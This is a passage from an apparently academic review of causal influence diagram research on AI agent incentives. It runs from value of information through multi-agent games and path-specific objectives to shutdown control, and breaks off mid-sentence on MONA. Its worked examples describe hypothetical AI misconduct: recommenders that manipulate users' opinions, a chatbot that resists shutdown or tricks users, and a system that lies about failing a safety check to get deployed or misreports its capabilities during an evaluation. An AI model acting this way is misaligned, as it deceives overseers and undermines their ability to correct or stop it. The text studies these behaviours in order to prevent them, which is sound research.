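That looks too optimistic for value of information, because an observation has value only if it can change the best decision. Suppose the recommender's information about a user moves the click probability of a political post between 0.7 and 0.8, while an apolitical post has a click probability of 0.5. The system shows the political post either way, so the information has no value to it. Small changes to these numbers don't alter that, so such cases aren't the rare coincidences that Meek's theorem sets aside.

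Armstrong's coin flip shows another source of false alarms. A single diagram that covers both heads and tails has to include every arrow that exists in either case, so it contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward, even though the two halves of that path never exist at the same time. To avoid this false alarm, the analyst has to know to draw a separate diagram for each case.

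These limits make the method most useful for checking a proposed design. If the diagram is right and the path is absent, the designers can rule out that incentive for that objective. If the path is present, they have to look at the numbers or run tests. Carey's thesis, which describes its approach as conceptual and theoretical, contains worked examples but no experiments on AI systems.

Everitt accepts this description. In an online discussion, he said that the primary value of work on causal influence diagrams is "conceptual clarification", and that whether anybody has practical algorithms for discovering causes from data is almost irrelevant to it. Many ideas in AI safety, such as influence, response and agency, depend on causality, and the aim is to work out how they relate to one another. Separating what an agent would like to control from what it can control through its decision is a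 good example, since it takes only one extra condition on a path and removes a real confusion. This defence makes a more modest claim for the work, though, because clear concepts don't assure anybody that a particular system is safe.

In November 2026, Jipu Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents* contrasted this descriptive analysis with its own approach of installing new incentives and measuring whether they change behaviour. Su proposes giving a long-running AI assistant more computing time, memory or permissions based on its verified results. In an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, persuasive wording in the prompt made no detectable difference to success. Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

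The contrast is partly fair, because a causal influence diagram doesn't tell designers which objective to choose. But the recommender example shows that it can help them compare objectives before they build anything. Su's own account also requires an incentive to enter the agent's decision problem, since otherwise it changes nothing. One way to check this is to look in a causal influence diagram for a path from the agent's decision through the promised resources to its utility.

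## Several decisions and several agents, 2021 to 2026

The four tests cover an agent that makes a single decision, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many, and people or other AI systems often respond to what it does. From 2021 onwards, researchers at Oxford and DeepMind extended the theory to sequences of decisions and to games. They also asked how to tell which parts of a system are agents. Asking this exposed a weakness in the original method, because two systems with different incentives can have the same influence diagram.

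### Value of information with several decisions

When there are several decisions, deleting one nonrequisite information link can make another link nonrequisite. Suppose a clerk reports on some figures to a manager who already has them. The manager doesn't need the report, and once the analyst deletes the link from the report to the manager's decision, the clerk doesn't need the figures either. The analyst therefore deletes links one at a time until only requisite ones remain, and the order doesn't change the result. In 2000, Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved that this procedure is sound for a class of diagrams they called soluble, meaning that an observation whose link is deleted is worthless in every model with that diagram.

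A diagram is soluble if its decisions have an order in which the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing what rules it followed earlier. To check this, the analyst gives every decision Dⁱ an extra parent, Πⁱ, which stands for the agent's policy at that decision. The diagram is soluble if, for every i,

$$\Pi^{<i}\;\perp\; U^i \;\mid\; \{D^i\}\cup \text{Pa}_{D^i}$$

where Π^{<i} are the policies at earlier decisions and Uⁱ are the utility nodes that Dⁱ can affect. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition. So does an agent that forgets only what no longer matters.

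An agent that leaves itself a note may not meet this condition. Suppose the agent sees how a coin landed, writes 0 or 1 on a note, and then forgets the result. Later it reads the note and has to say whether the coin landed heads or tails. It can't tell what a 1 means unless it knows the rule it used when writing the note.

In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved that the deletion procedure is also complete for chance events. If the link from a chance event to a decision survives the procedure, observing that event has value in at least one model with that diagram. Van Merwijk and Carey, the equal first authors, were at Oxford, and Everitt was at DeepMind.

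To prove completeness, they had to build, for every surviving link, a model in which the observation is useful. The construction that works for one decision can fail when there are two. Suppose an agent sees a coin at both decisions and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the coin. It can match the coin using only what it sees at the second decision, so seeing the coin at the first does not increase its reward.

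The remedy is to add a test that the agent can be certain of passing only by using what it learned earlier. In one example, the coin shows 0 or 1, and two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random bit. At the first decision, the agent opens a box. At the second, it sees the coin, the number of the open box and the bit inside, then names a box and states which bit it contains. It gets one point if it states the bit correctly and another if the number of the box it named matches the coin.

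If the agent sees the coin before opening a box, it opens the matching one and gets 2 points. If it doesn't see the coin, it opens the wrong box half the time. When that happens, its best option is to name the matching box and guess the contents, for an average of 1.5 points. Without seeing the coin, it therefore averages 1.75 points overall, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25 points. Van Merwijk and colleagues copy and prune parts of the diagram so that many such tests don't interfere with one another, then link the tests together, starting from the last decision.

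They applied the result to an AI system that receives orders from a person while it works. The orders can have value of information, which makes precise an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from people's orders.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. If nothing random influences an agent's first choice, an optimal policy can fix that choice in advance, and the agent never needs to remember it. The deletion procedure can still keep the link that represents this memory. The theorem also covers only value of information, and Van Merwijk and colleagues left the other three incentive concepts for future work.

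### Agents that forget

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) studied insoluble diagrams in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The agent with the note is their simplest case. It names the coin correctly every time if it can read the note, and half the time if it can't, so the note is worth 0.5. The theorem for soluble diagrams can't establish this, both because the diagram is insoluble and because the note is one of the agent's own decisions.

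In larger insoluble diagrams, the proof can fail because the agent can use an earlier decision to pass on information. Suppose the agent has to name a secret bit at its final decision, where it sees a random key. At an earlier decision, it saw both the key and an encrypted copy of the secret. It could have decoded the secret then and passed it on through its earlier choice. It would then not need the key at the final decision.

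Carey and colleagues solve this by making the secret too large to pass on. The secret is now two bits, and the key determines which of them the earlier decision sees. That decision can pass on only one bit, and the final decision must name one of the two secret bits and state its value. The agent always succeeds with the key, but at most 75% of the time without it, because it then needs both the position and the value of the bit and receives only one bit of information.

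By their theorem, every observation in a diagram has value in some model if the diagram meets three conditions. Every decision must be able to affect the utility. Every observation must have an open route to the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Every observation must also be able to carry information about the utility to somebody who already knows all the agent's other decisions and what else the agent observed when making them.

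The third condition comes from a broader test that Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published in 2020 for showing that an observation is not useful. Nobody has shown whether that test is complete, so for some forgetful agents an analyst can neither rule out that an observation is useful nor find a model in which it is.

### Games and empty threats

A multi-agent influence diagram assigns every decision and utility node to an agent. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams in 2003 as a compact way to represent and solve games. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

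Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova give an example in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), in which a country threatens to retaliate if a rival attacks. The country either commits itself to retaliation or bluffs, and the rival sees which before deciding whether to attack. If the rival attacks a committed country, both lose 1,000. If it attacks a bluffing country, the rival gains 1 and the country loses 1. If the rival doesn't attack, a committed country gains 1 at the rival's expense, and a bluffing country gains nothing.

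In one equilibrium, the rival plans to attack whatever the country does, so the country bluffs. But the rival would lose 1,000 instead of 1 if it attacked a committed country, so the plan isn't credible. To exclude such cases, game theorists require the policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that players could play separately. That leaves one solution, in which the country commits and the rival attacks only if the country bluffs.

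*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines subgames directly on multi-agent influence diagrams. A diagram often has more subgames than the equivalent game tree, so the analyst can exclude more empty threats and find equilibria faster. Its authors were Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Carey, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge at Oxford, and Everitt at DeepMind.

Their main contribution is the causal game, a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent cause and effect. Because a game can have several equilibria, they ask whether an intervention has a given result in all of them. The answer also depends on whether the players know about the intervention when they choose their policies.

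### Intervening before or after the players choose

Hammond and colleagues represent this difference with a mechanised causal graph, which has a second node for every variable. The extra node stands for the probabilities of a chance event or the player's policy for a decision. An arrow from one extra node to another shows that the second responds to changes in the first. These arrows can form loops because each player's policy may depend on the other's.

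*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), for example, draws a textbook game in this way. Ann and Ben each choose between the opera and the football without consulting each other. Both want company, but Ann prefers the opera and Ben prefers the football.

| | Ben at the opera | Ben at the football |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at the opera | Ann 2, Ben 1 | Both 0 |
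| Ann at the football | Both 0 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |

In the mechanised graph, Ann's policy has incoming arrows from her own payoffs and from Ben's policy, but not from Ben's payoffs. If Ben came to like opera more but kept the same policy, Ann would have no reason to change hers.

The game has three equilibria. In the first, Ann and Ben both go to the opera, and in the second, they both go to the football. In the third, Ann chooses the opera with probability 2/3 and Ben chooses it with probability 1/3.

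Suppose somebody sends Ann to the opera. If this happens before the players choose their policies, and they know about it, Ben goes too. If it happens afterwards, he does whatever he had already planned.

| Equilibrium without the intervention | Average payoffs if Ann is sent before policies are chosen | Average payoffs if Ann is sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the opera | Ann 2, Ben 1 | Ann 2, Ben 1 |
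| Both at the football | Ann 2, Ben 1 | Both 0 |
| Mixed | Ann 2, Ben 1 | Ann 2/3, Ben 1/3 |

Sending Ann to the opera in advance therefore guarantees her a payoff of 2, but sending her there later doesn't. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes one of the extra nodes, and a post-policy intervention changes the ordinary node for the decision or event.

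For a learning system, a pre-policy intervention is a change that lasts throughout training, so the system can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention is a change in one episode after training. The definition of a response incentive uses post-policy interventions. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where some agents know about a change and others don't. It also shows that any intervention can be built from four basic types.

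PyCID, an open-source Python library, implements much of this theory. Fox, Everitt, Carey and others described it in 2021, and van Merwijk and colleagues later added their test for several decisions. Benthall and Lujan (2026), from outside the group, mention PyCID in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, which adapts the group's models to economics. They too value being able to split a large problem into easier parts. But Vonk and colleagues, whose review aims to help people use causal games, write that practical applications remain limited.

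### Players who misunderstand the game

Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) assume that all the players know the game they are in, know that the others know it, and so on. An AI system under evaluation may lack this knowledge. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) removes the assumption.

In their example, a person tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The person can see them and then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

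The system misunderstands the test. It believes that the person can't see its capabilities and that the person wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system, so it always reports low capabilities. This works in the game it imagines, because a person who learns nothing from the report still expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deployment. In reality, the person catches the system whenever its capabilities are high and doesn't deploy it. The system averages 0.8 and the person 0.9, whereas each would have got 1 if the system had been honest.

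This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the real game or of the one the system imagines. Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with one diagram for reality and one for each agent's view of reality, including its view of what the others believe. They prove that Nash equilibria exist, but argue that they are often unrealistic. Their alternative limits how many levels of belief about belief each agent has. The analyst finds the best policy at the deepest level, then the best response to it one level up, and so on up to the real game.

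### Finding agents by experiment

In all these models, somebody has to decide in advance which parts of a system are agents. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt wrote mostly with DeepMind colleagues, offers an experimental test. A system counts as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy.

A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it, but the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does count, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy is usually not an agent once it is frozen after training, but the training process is. On this definition, incentive analysis mainly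 describes what training would produce in different worlds.

The method builds a mechanised causal graph from interventions and then looks for agents in it. The mouse on the ice, which heads the other way if it usually slips, illustrates the steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. The mouse's policy responds both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese usually is.
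2. Check whether the mouse cares about each of these for its own sake. If its position no longer determines whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position is only a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese, so getting the cheese is its utility.
3. Cut the effects of the mouse's choice. If its choice makes no difference to anything, its policy stops responding. This identifies the choice as a decision.
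4. Group each decision with the utilities that its policy responds to. Each connected group is one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can change any rule and let the agents adapt. A reinforcement learning system must be retrained to adapt, so the method is practical mainly in simulations that need little compute.

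The method also assumes that no two agents share a utility. If a robot and a person have exactly the same utility, the method classifies them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own utility only by influencing another agent's policy. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true utility is missing, the method labels its causes as utilities.

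The test for agents also revealed the problem with influence diagrams. The redesigned recommender earns reward for predicted clicks. If its prediction model learns from past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph shows this path, but the influence diagram is the same whether or not the path exists.

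Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if every rule that responds to changes in other rules is an agent's policy. This is a serious restriction, because a prediction or reward model trained on human behaviour is likely to violate it. An analyst can't check the condition from the influence diagram alone.

### The actor-critic puzzle

Some reinforcement learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. During training, the actor learns to choose the actions the critic rates highest, and the critic learns to predict the actual rewards.

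In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a problem with analysing such systems. If an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, its decision is a set of predictions, and its utility is their accuracy. The state of the world and the reward don't lie on the path from the predictions to their accuracy, so the test shows no instrumental control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole clearly learns to change the world in order to get reward.

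The method in *Discovering Agents* finds two agents, which reveals the modelling mistake, but the test for instrumental control incentives applies to only one. A simpler diagram, in which a single agent's action affects the state and the state determines the reward, gives the expected answer. Kenton and colleagues thought this diagram was also accurate, but didn't prove that an analyst may replace two agents with one.

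Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the proof in 2026. Jørgensen and Sebastian Weichwald were at the University of Copenhagen, and Hammond had moved to the Cooperative AI Foundation. They used causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. Roughly, the simple model is valid if every intervention it represents has the same result in both models.

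Suppose there are two actions and two states, 0 and 1. Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of reward in the two states. The critic's best prediction for action a is

$$q_a=(1-s_a)\,r_0+s_a\,r_1$$

In one example, action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.9. The reward probabilities are 0.1 in state 0 and 0.7 in state 1. The predictions are then 0.22 for action 0 and 0.64 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two reward probabilities are swapped and both parts adapt, the predictions become 0.58 and 0.16, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices.

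This holds for all values of the probabilities, because q_a is exactly the average reward from action a. The one-agent diagram is therefore valid, and the usual test correctly finds an incentive to control the state. This resolves Christiano's puzzle for a system that makes one decision and has a perfectly accurate critic. If the critic is wrong, the actor maximises the mistaken prediction, and the two models can give different results.

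### When a group acts as one agent

The same approach can test whether any group of agents behaves like a single one. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems might together form an agent whose goals and abilities differ from those of its members. They count a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts what it does, including how it responds to interventions.

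Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. They can get stuck on 0, since neither gains by switching alone, whereas one agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair isn't a collective agent if each responds to the other's current policy, but it is if each expects the other to adapt to its choice. The method in *Discovering Agents* would have grouped them together in both cases.

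Jørgensen and colleagues also looked at how well a country's voters resemble a single agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total pollution of all five, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers then reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to convert the citizens' new preferences into preferences for each country. To make predictions for 500 further changes, they treated the countries as five agents with utilities of the same form. The baseline was to predict that pollution would stay the same. The errors below are averages for each country, added together.

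| Voting method | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Randomly chosen dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result is mainly a check on the method. Under that rule, citizens receive payments that make it worthwhile to report their preferences honestly, and the sum of their utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so a country is exactly the type of agent the researchers assumed. The median vote is more informative because it was not guaranteed to fit.

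The dictator result is harder to interpret. The pollution level depends on whose name is drawn, but the network makes only one prediction per country, without access to that name. Even the best possible prediction would often be far off, so the large error is partly due to the randomness of the draw.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the framework to groups of AI agents, including language models, but their models describe only the policies that agents settle on. Learning agents that keep adjusting to one another may cycle between policies and never settle.

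## Objectives that give no reason to manipulate, resist or deceive, 2022 to 2025

An incentive diagram shows a designer which incentives an objective allows. From 2022 onwards, researchers also started with a path in the diagram that they wanted to remove and derived an objective that lacked it. They used the causal models behind the diagrams to define conduct that designers want to prevent, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving people.

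### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove any reason for a recommender to influence its users' opinions. Its operator could instead penalise it for making those opinions worse, but somebody would then have to decide which opinions are better. Sebastian Farquhar was at both Oxford and DeepMind, Carey at Oxford and Everitt at DeepMind. Their funders included DeepMind and the Leverhulme Trust.

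"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" (2022) calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and calls everything else the robust state. A reward can be hard to write because nobody has a defensible ranking of the outcomes, as with political views, or because the designers can't describe their ranking precisely. The law may also forbid some rewards. For example, rewarding a trading agent for moving the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation. If the delicate part is the reward function itself, the agent could rewrite it so that it no longer penalises the rewriting.

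For each action the agent considers, the method has three steps:

1. Predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took some default action instead.
2. Predict how everything else would develop after the action under consideration, with the delicate state following its default course.
3. Score the action by the reward in that mixed world.

In symbols, if *a* is the action, ā the default action, π the agent's policy for later decisions and Z the delicate state, the score is

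$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

up to a constant. This is another nested counterfactual, like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. In the diagram, it deletes the arrows that run from the agent's actions and the robust state into the later delicate state. No path then runs from the decision through the delicate state to the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive there.

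The designers have to choose the default. They can simulate what a policy they trust would do, write a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze it at its present value. The default must not depend on the agent's current action, or the incentive returns. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases with different defaults. These include the recommender that maximises predicted clicks from users' original opinions, and most remedies for reward tampering.

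The mixed world never occurs, because it combines the delicate state from one course of events with the rest of another. If the agent makes more than one decision, no experiment can measure the score, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables work.

In one small example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the agent's calculations, the agent expects no reward from the short route and takes the long one.

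Now suppose the agent acts at random 10% of the time and knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way on purpose, because the person is no longer standing there. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, since the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause. The objective keeps the agent from using the person as a means to its end, but gives it no reason to pull them out of the river.

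### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks learned to predict which articles each user would click. A click earned a reward of 1 and made users of that type more likely to return. Users also became more interested in the topics they saw.

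Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection created the unwanted incentive, because a network could outscore the others by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but left loyalty in the robust state, because they thought a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then changed the score used for selection to exclude clicks gained by changing tastes.

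They tried three defaults: tastes as they were at the start, tastes that drifted by a fixed rule, and tastes as a random recommender would have left them. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with the random-recommender default working slightly better. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

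Krueger's own remedy was to keep moving the networks between groups of users, so that no network benefited for long from changing its users. This reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because the moves made the networks more accurate in the long run, and accurate networks keep showing each user the same topics.

Tastes also kept drifting under the path-specific objectives, and somewhat even when the recommendations were random. As with the recommender redesigned to maximise predicted clicks, the side effect persisted without the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

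The simulated users were designed to be unstable. Real users might be unstable too, if the content they find most interesting also radicalises them.

Nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable, although a single bad case proves that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. This is weak assurance when a feed chooses much of what somebody reads. Stability looks like a safer assumption for an isolated piece of software, such as the code that computes a reward. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the earlier proposals depended on stability without acknowledging it.

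### What it takes to stay in control

An agent with no reason to resist shutdown could still leave people unable to shut it down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore started from the behaviour people need from an agent and worked out what each kind of behaviour guarantees. Carey's affiliation on the paper was Oxford's Department of Statistics.

Their model of a shutdown problem contains the path

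$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

D₁ is what the agent does before the person decides whether to stop it. H is the person's request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down", and D₂ is the agent's response. S records whether the agent and any helpers it has created actually shut down, with S = 0 if they do. U is the person's utility, with 0 as neutral. Separating D₂ from S allows for an agent that tries to obey but can't, because it has already built helpers that won't stop.

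The running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could manipulate users into staying, or open a new window after they ask it to stop. Suppose half the users gain 1 from further conversation, the other half lose 1, and shutting down gives 0. A chatbot that lets users decide without interference and does as they ask gives them 1/2 on average.

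Carey and Everitt define three properties:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever the person asks, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" extends this to requests the person would not normally make.
- **Vigilance.** The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than stopping it. The agent must act so that this always holds, for instance by not hiding its plans.
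- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the person no worse off than neutral on average, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over a service that would collapse if the agent shut down. A vigilant person would then have no reason to ask it to stop.

An agent with all three properties is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that its expected utility to the person is never negative. When shutting down is better, a vigilant person asks for it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is worth at least as much as shutting down. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

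This kind of control needs constant supervision. A "shutdown aligned" agent instead stops whenever it should, whether or not anybody asks it to. If it is also cautious, it has the same guarantee of non-negative utility. But a chatbot could trick every user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they request. It would still stop in exactly the right cases and give users the same average of 1/2.

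The difference appears when people's values change. If users came to care only about being obeyed, the tricky chatbot would give them −1, while shutting down would give 0. Alexander Turner had called an agent non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as without it after such a change. Carey and Everitt prove that being obedient and ensuring vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for an agent to be non-obstructive under every change that leaves the person as vigilant as before. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction, which is the paper's clearest argument for preferring an agent that follows instructions to one that merely guesses correctly.

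The definitions still permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the benefit outweighs the harm. The properties also depend on both the agent and the particular person supervising it, so an agent that is safe with an attentive supervisor may be unsafe with a distracted one.

### Where the known algorithms fall short

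Carey and Everitt compared three existing algorithms and added one of their own.

| Algorithm | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Compensates the agent for what it would lose by a shutdown request | Agent doesn't prepare for a request, so it may build helpers that won't stop |
| Causal indifference | Agent plans for both a request and no request, ignoring its own influence on which one comes | Agent has no reason to keep the person informed |
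| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Agent learns the person's values from their behaviour and maximises them | Agent may overrule a person who makes mistakes or whom it misunderstands |
| Constrained optimisation (new) | Agent does its task subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | Designers need the person's true utility function to state the constraints |

Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility is a version of utility indifference for agents that make many decisions. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a path-specific objective that ignores the path from the agent's early behaviour to the request.

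Both kinds of indifference fail in an example where manipulating the person happens to raise the agent's reward for some other reason. The manipulation also stops some people who need to shut the agent down from asking. The agent obeys every request it receives, but each person who doesn't ask loses 4 in utility. The average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. As in the recommender simulation, the agent had no incentive to influence the delicate variable, in this case the request, but damaged it anyway.

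Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails differently, because it can give an agent a reason to manipulate a person when it thinks it can correct for the effect. Suppose a person wants one of three things and will say which, but manipulation shifts their answer in a regular way. An agent that thinks it knows the shift can manipulate them and work out what they want from the shifted answer. This scores more than 2/3 if the agent is right about the shift and −2/3 if it is wrong, while leaving the person alone and doing what they ask scores 2/3 either way. The method can work well when the agent has an accurate model of the person, but one purpose of shutdown is to protect people when the agent's model is wrong.

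The new algorithm always produces a shutdown instructable agent if such an agent is possible. Carey and Everitt concede, however, that designers who already had the person's utility function could tell the agent to maximise it. They see the definitions as targets for partial methods. Having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person could help with vigilance, and penalising large or irreversible effects could help with caution. Vigilance with probability one is a strict target, and they expect some existing methods to miss it.

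### What an agent intends

The original 2015 definition of corrigibility requires that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt's definitions cover only behaviour and its results, which makes them easier to test but leaves out intent. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt defined deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share.

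*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gave a causal definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Its co-author Everitt was at Google DeepMind, and the other four were at Imperial College London.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the fire costs Bob 10, so burning the garage is worth 90 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay in any case, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, which is more than 90, so Bob intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed in any case, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so Bob doesn't intend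 to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, but not their broader notion of indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects.

Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y in a set of situations W if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\big]$$

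On the right, the agent follows the alternative, but in the situations W the outcomes Y are whatever π would have produced. Neither set may contain anything unnecessary. This condition allows an agent to have several reasons at once. A donor may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, and might keep the money if any one of these were missing. The donor intends all three outcomes, but doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

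The definition also distinguishes outcomes an agent intends from those that just happen to benefit it. Suppose a video service earns reward when a user keeps watching, which it can achieve by showing either videos the user likes or addictive ones. If it shows addictive videos, it intends the user to keep watching. But if the user falls asleep with the app running, the service gets its reward whatever it showed, so it doesn't intend that viewing. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can give the opposite result in both cases, because it is based on the best outcome the agent might get, including outcomes the agent can't affect.

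Suppose an AI system knows that it failed a safety check but reports that it passed, because its supervisor will then deploy it. If the supervisor were going to believe it had passed no matter what the system reported, an honest report would have suited the system just as well. Under the definition, the system therefore intends the false belief, and the report is deceptive. If the system had believed it passed because of a faulty log, the report would be false but not deceptive.

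Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, which is whether there is a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. If an objective removes this path, an optimal agent therefore cannot intend the outcome. Unlike an incentive, which concerns every optimal policy, an intention concerns the reasons for the policy an agent actually follows.

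### Testing intentions in a game and in GPT-4

An AI system's beliefs are hard to observe, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. This test agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

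They apply the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change course, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

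Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user to seek help. In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept trying if the user said "apple" instead.

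These are single conversations chosen to illustrate the definition, and one shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome it was supposed to guarantee. This is a general difficulty in testing language models, because changing the prompt to guarantee an outcome also gives the model new information.

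### MONA: learning one step at a time

Path-specific objectives require someone to mark the delicate state in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that removes incentives over everything beyond the current step. They thank Everitt, who wasn't an author, for conversations about applying the incentive framework.

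They want to prevent plans in which one step prepares the ground for undeserved reward at a later step. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

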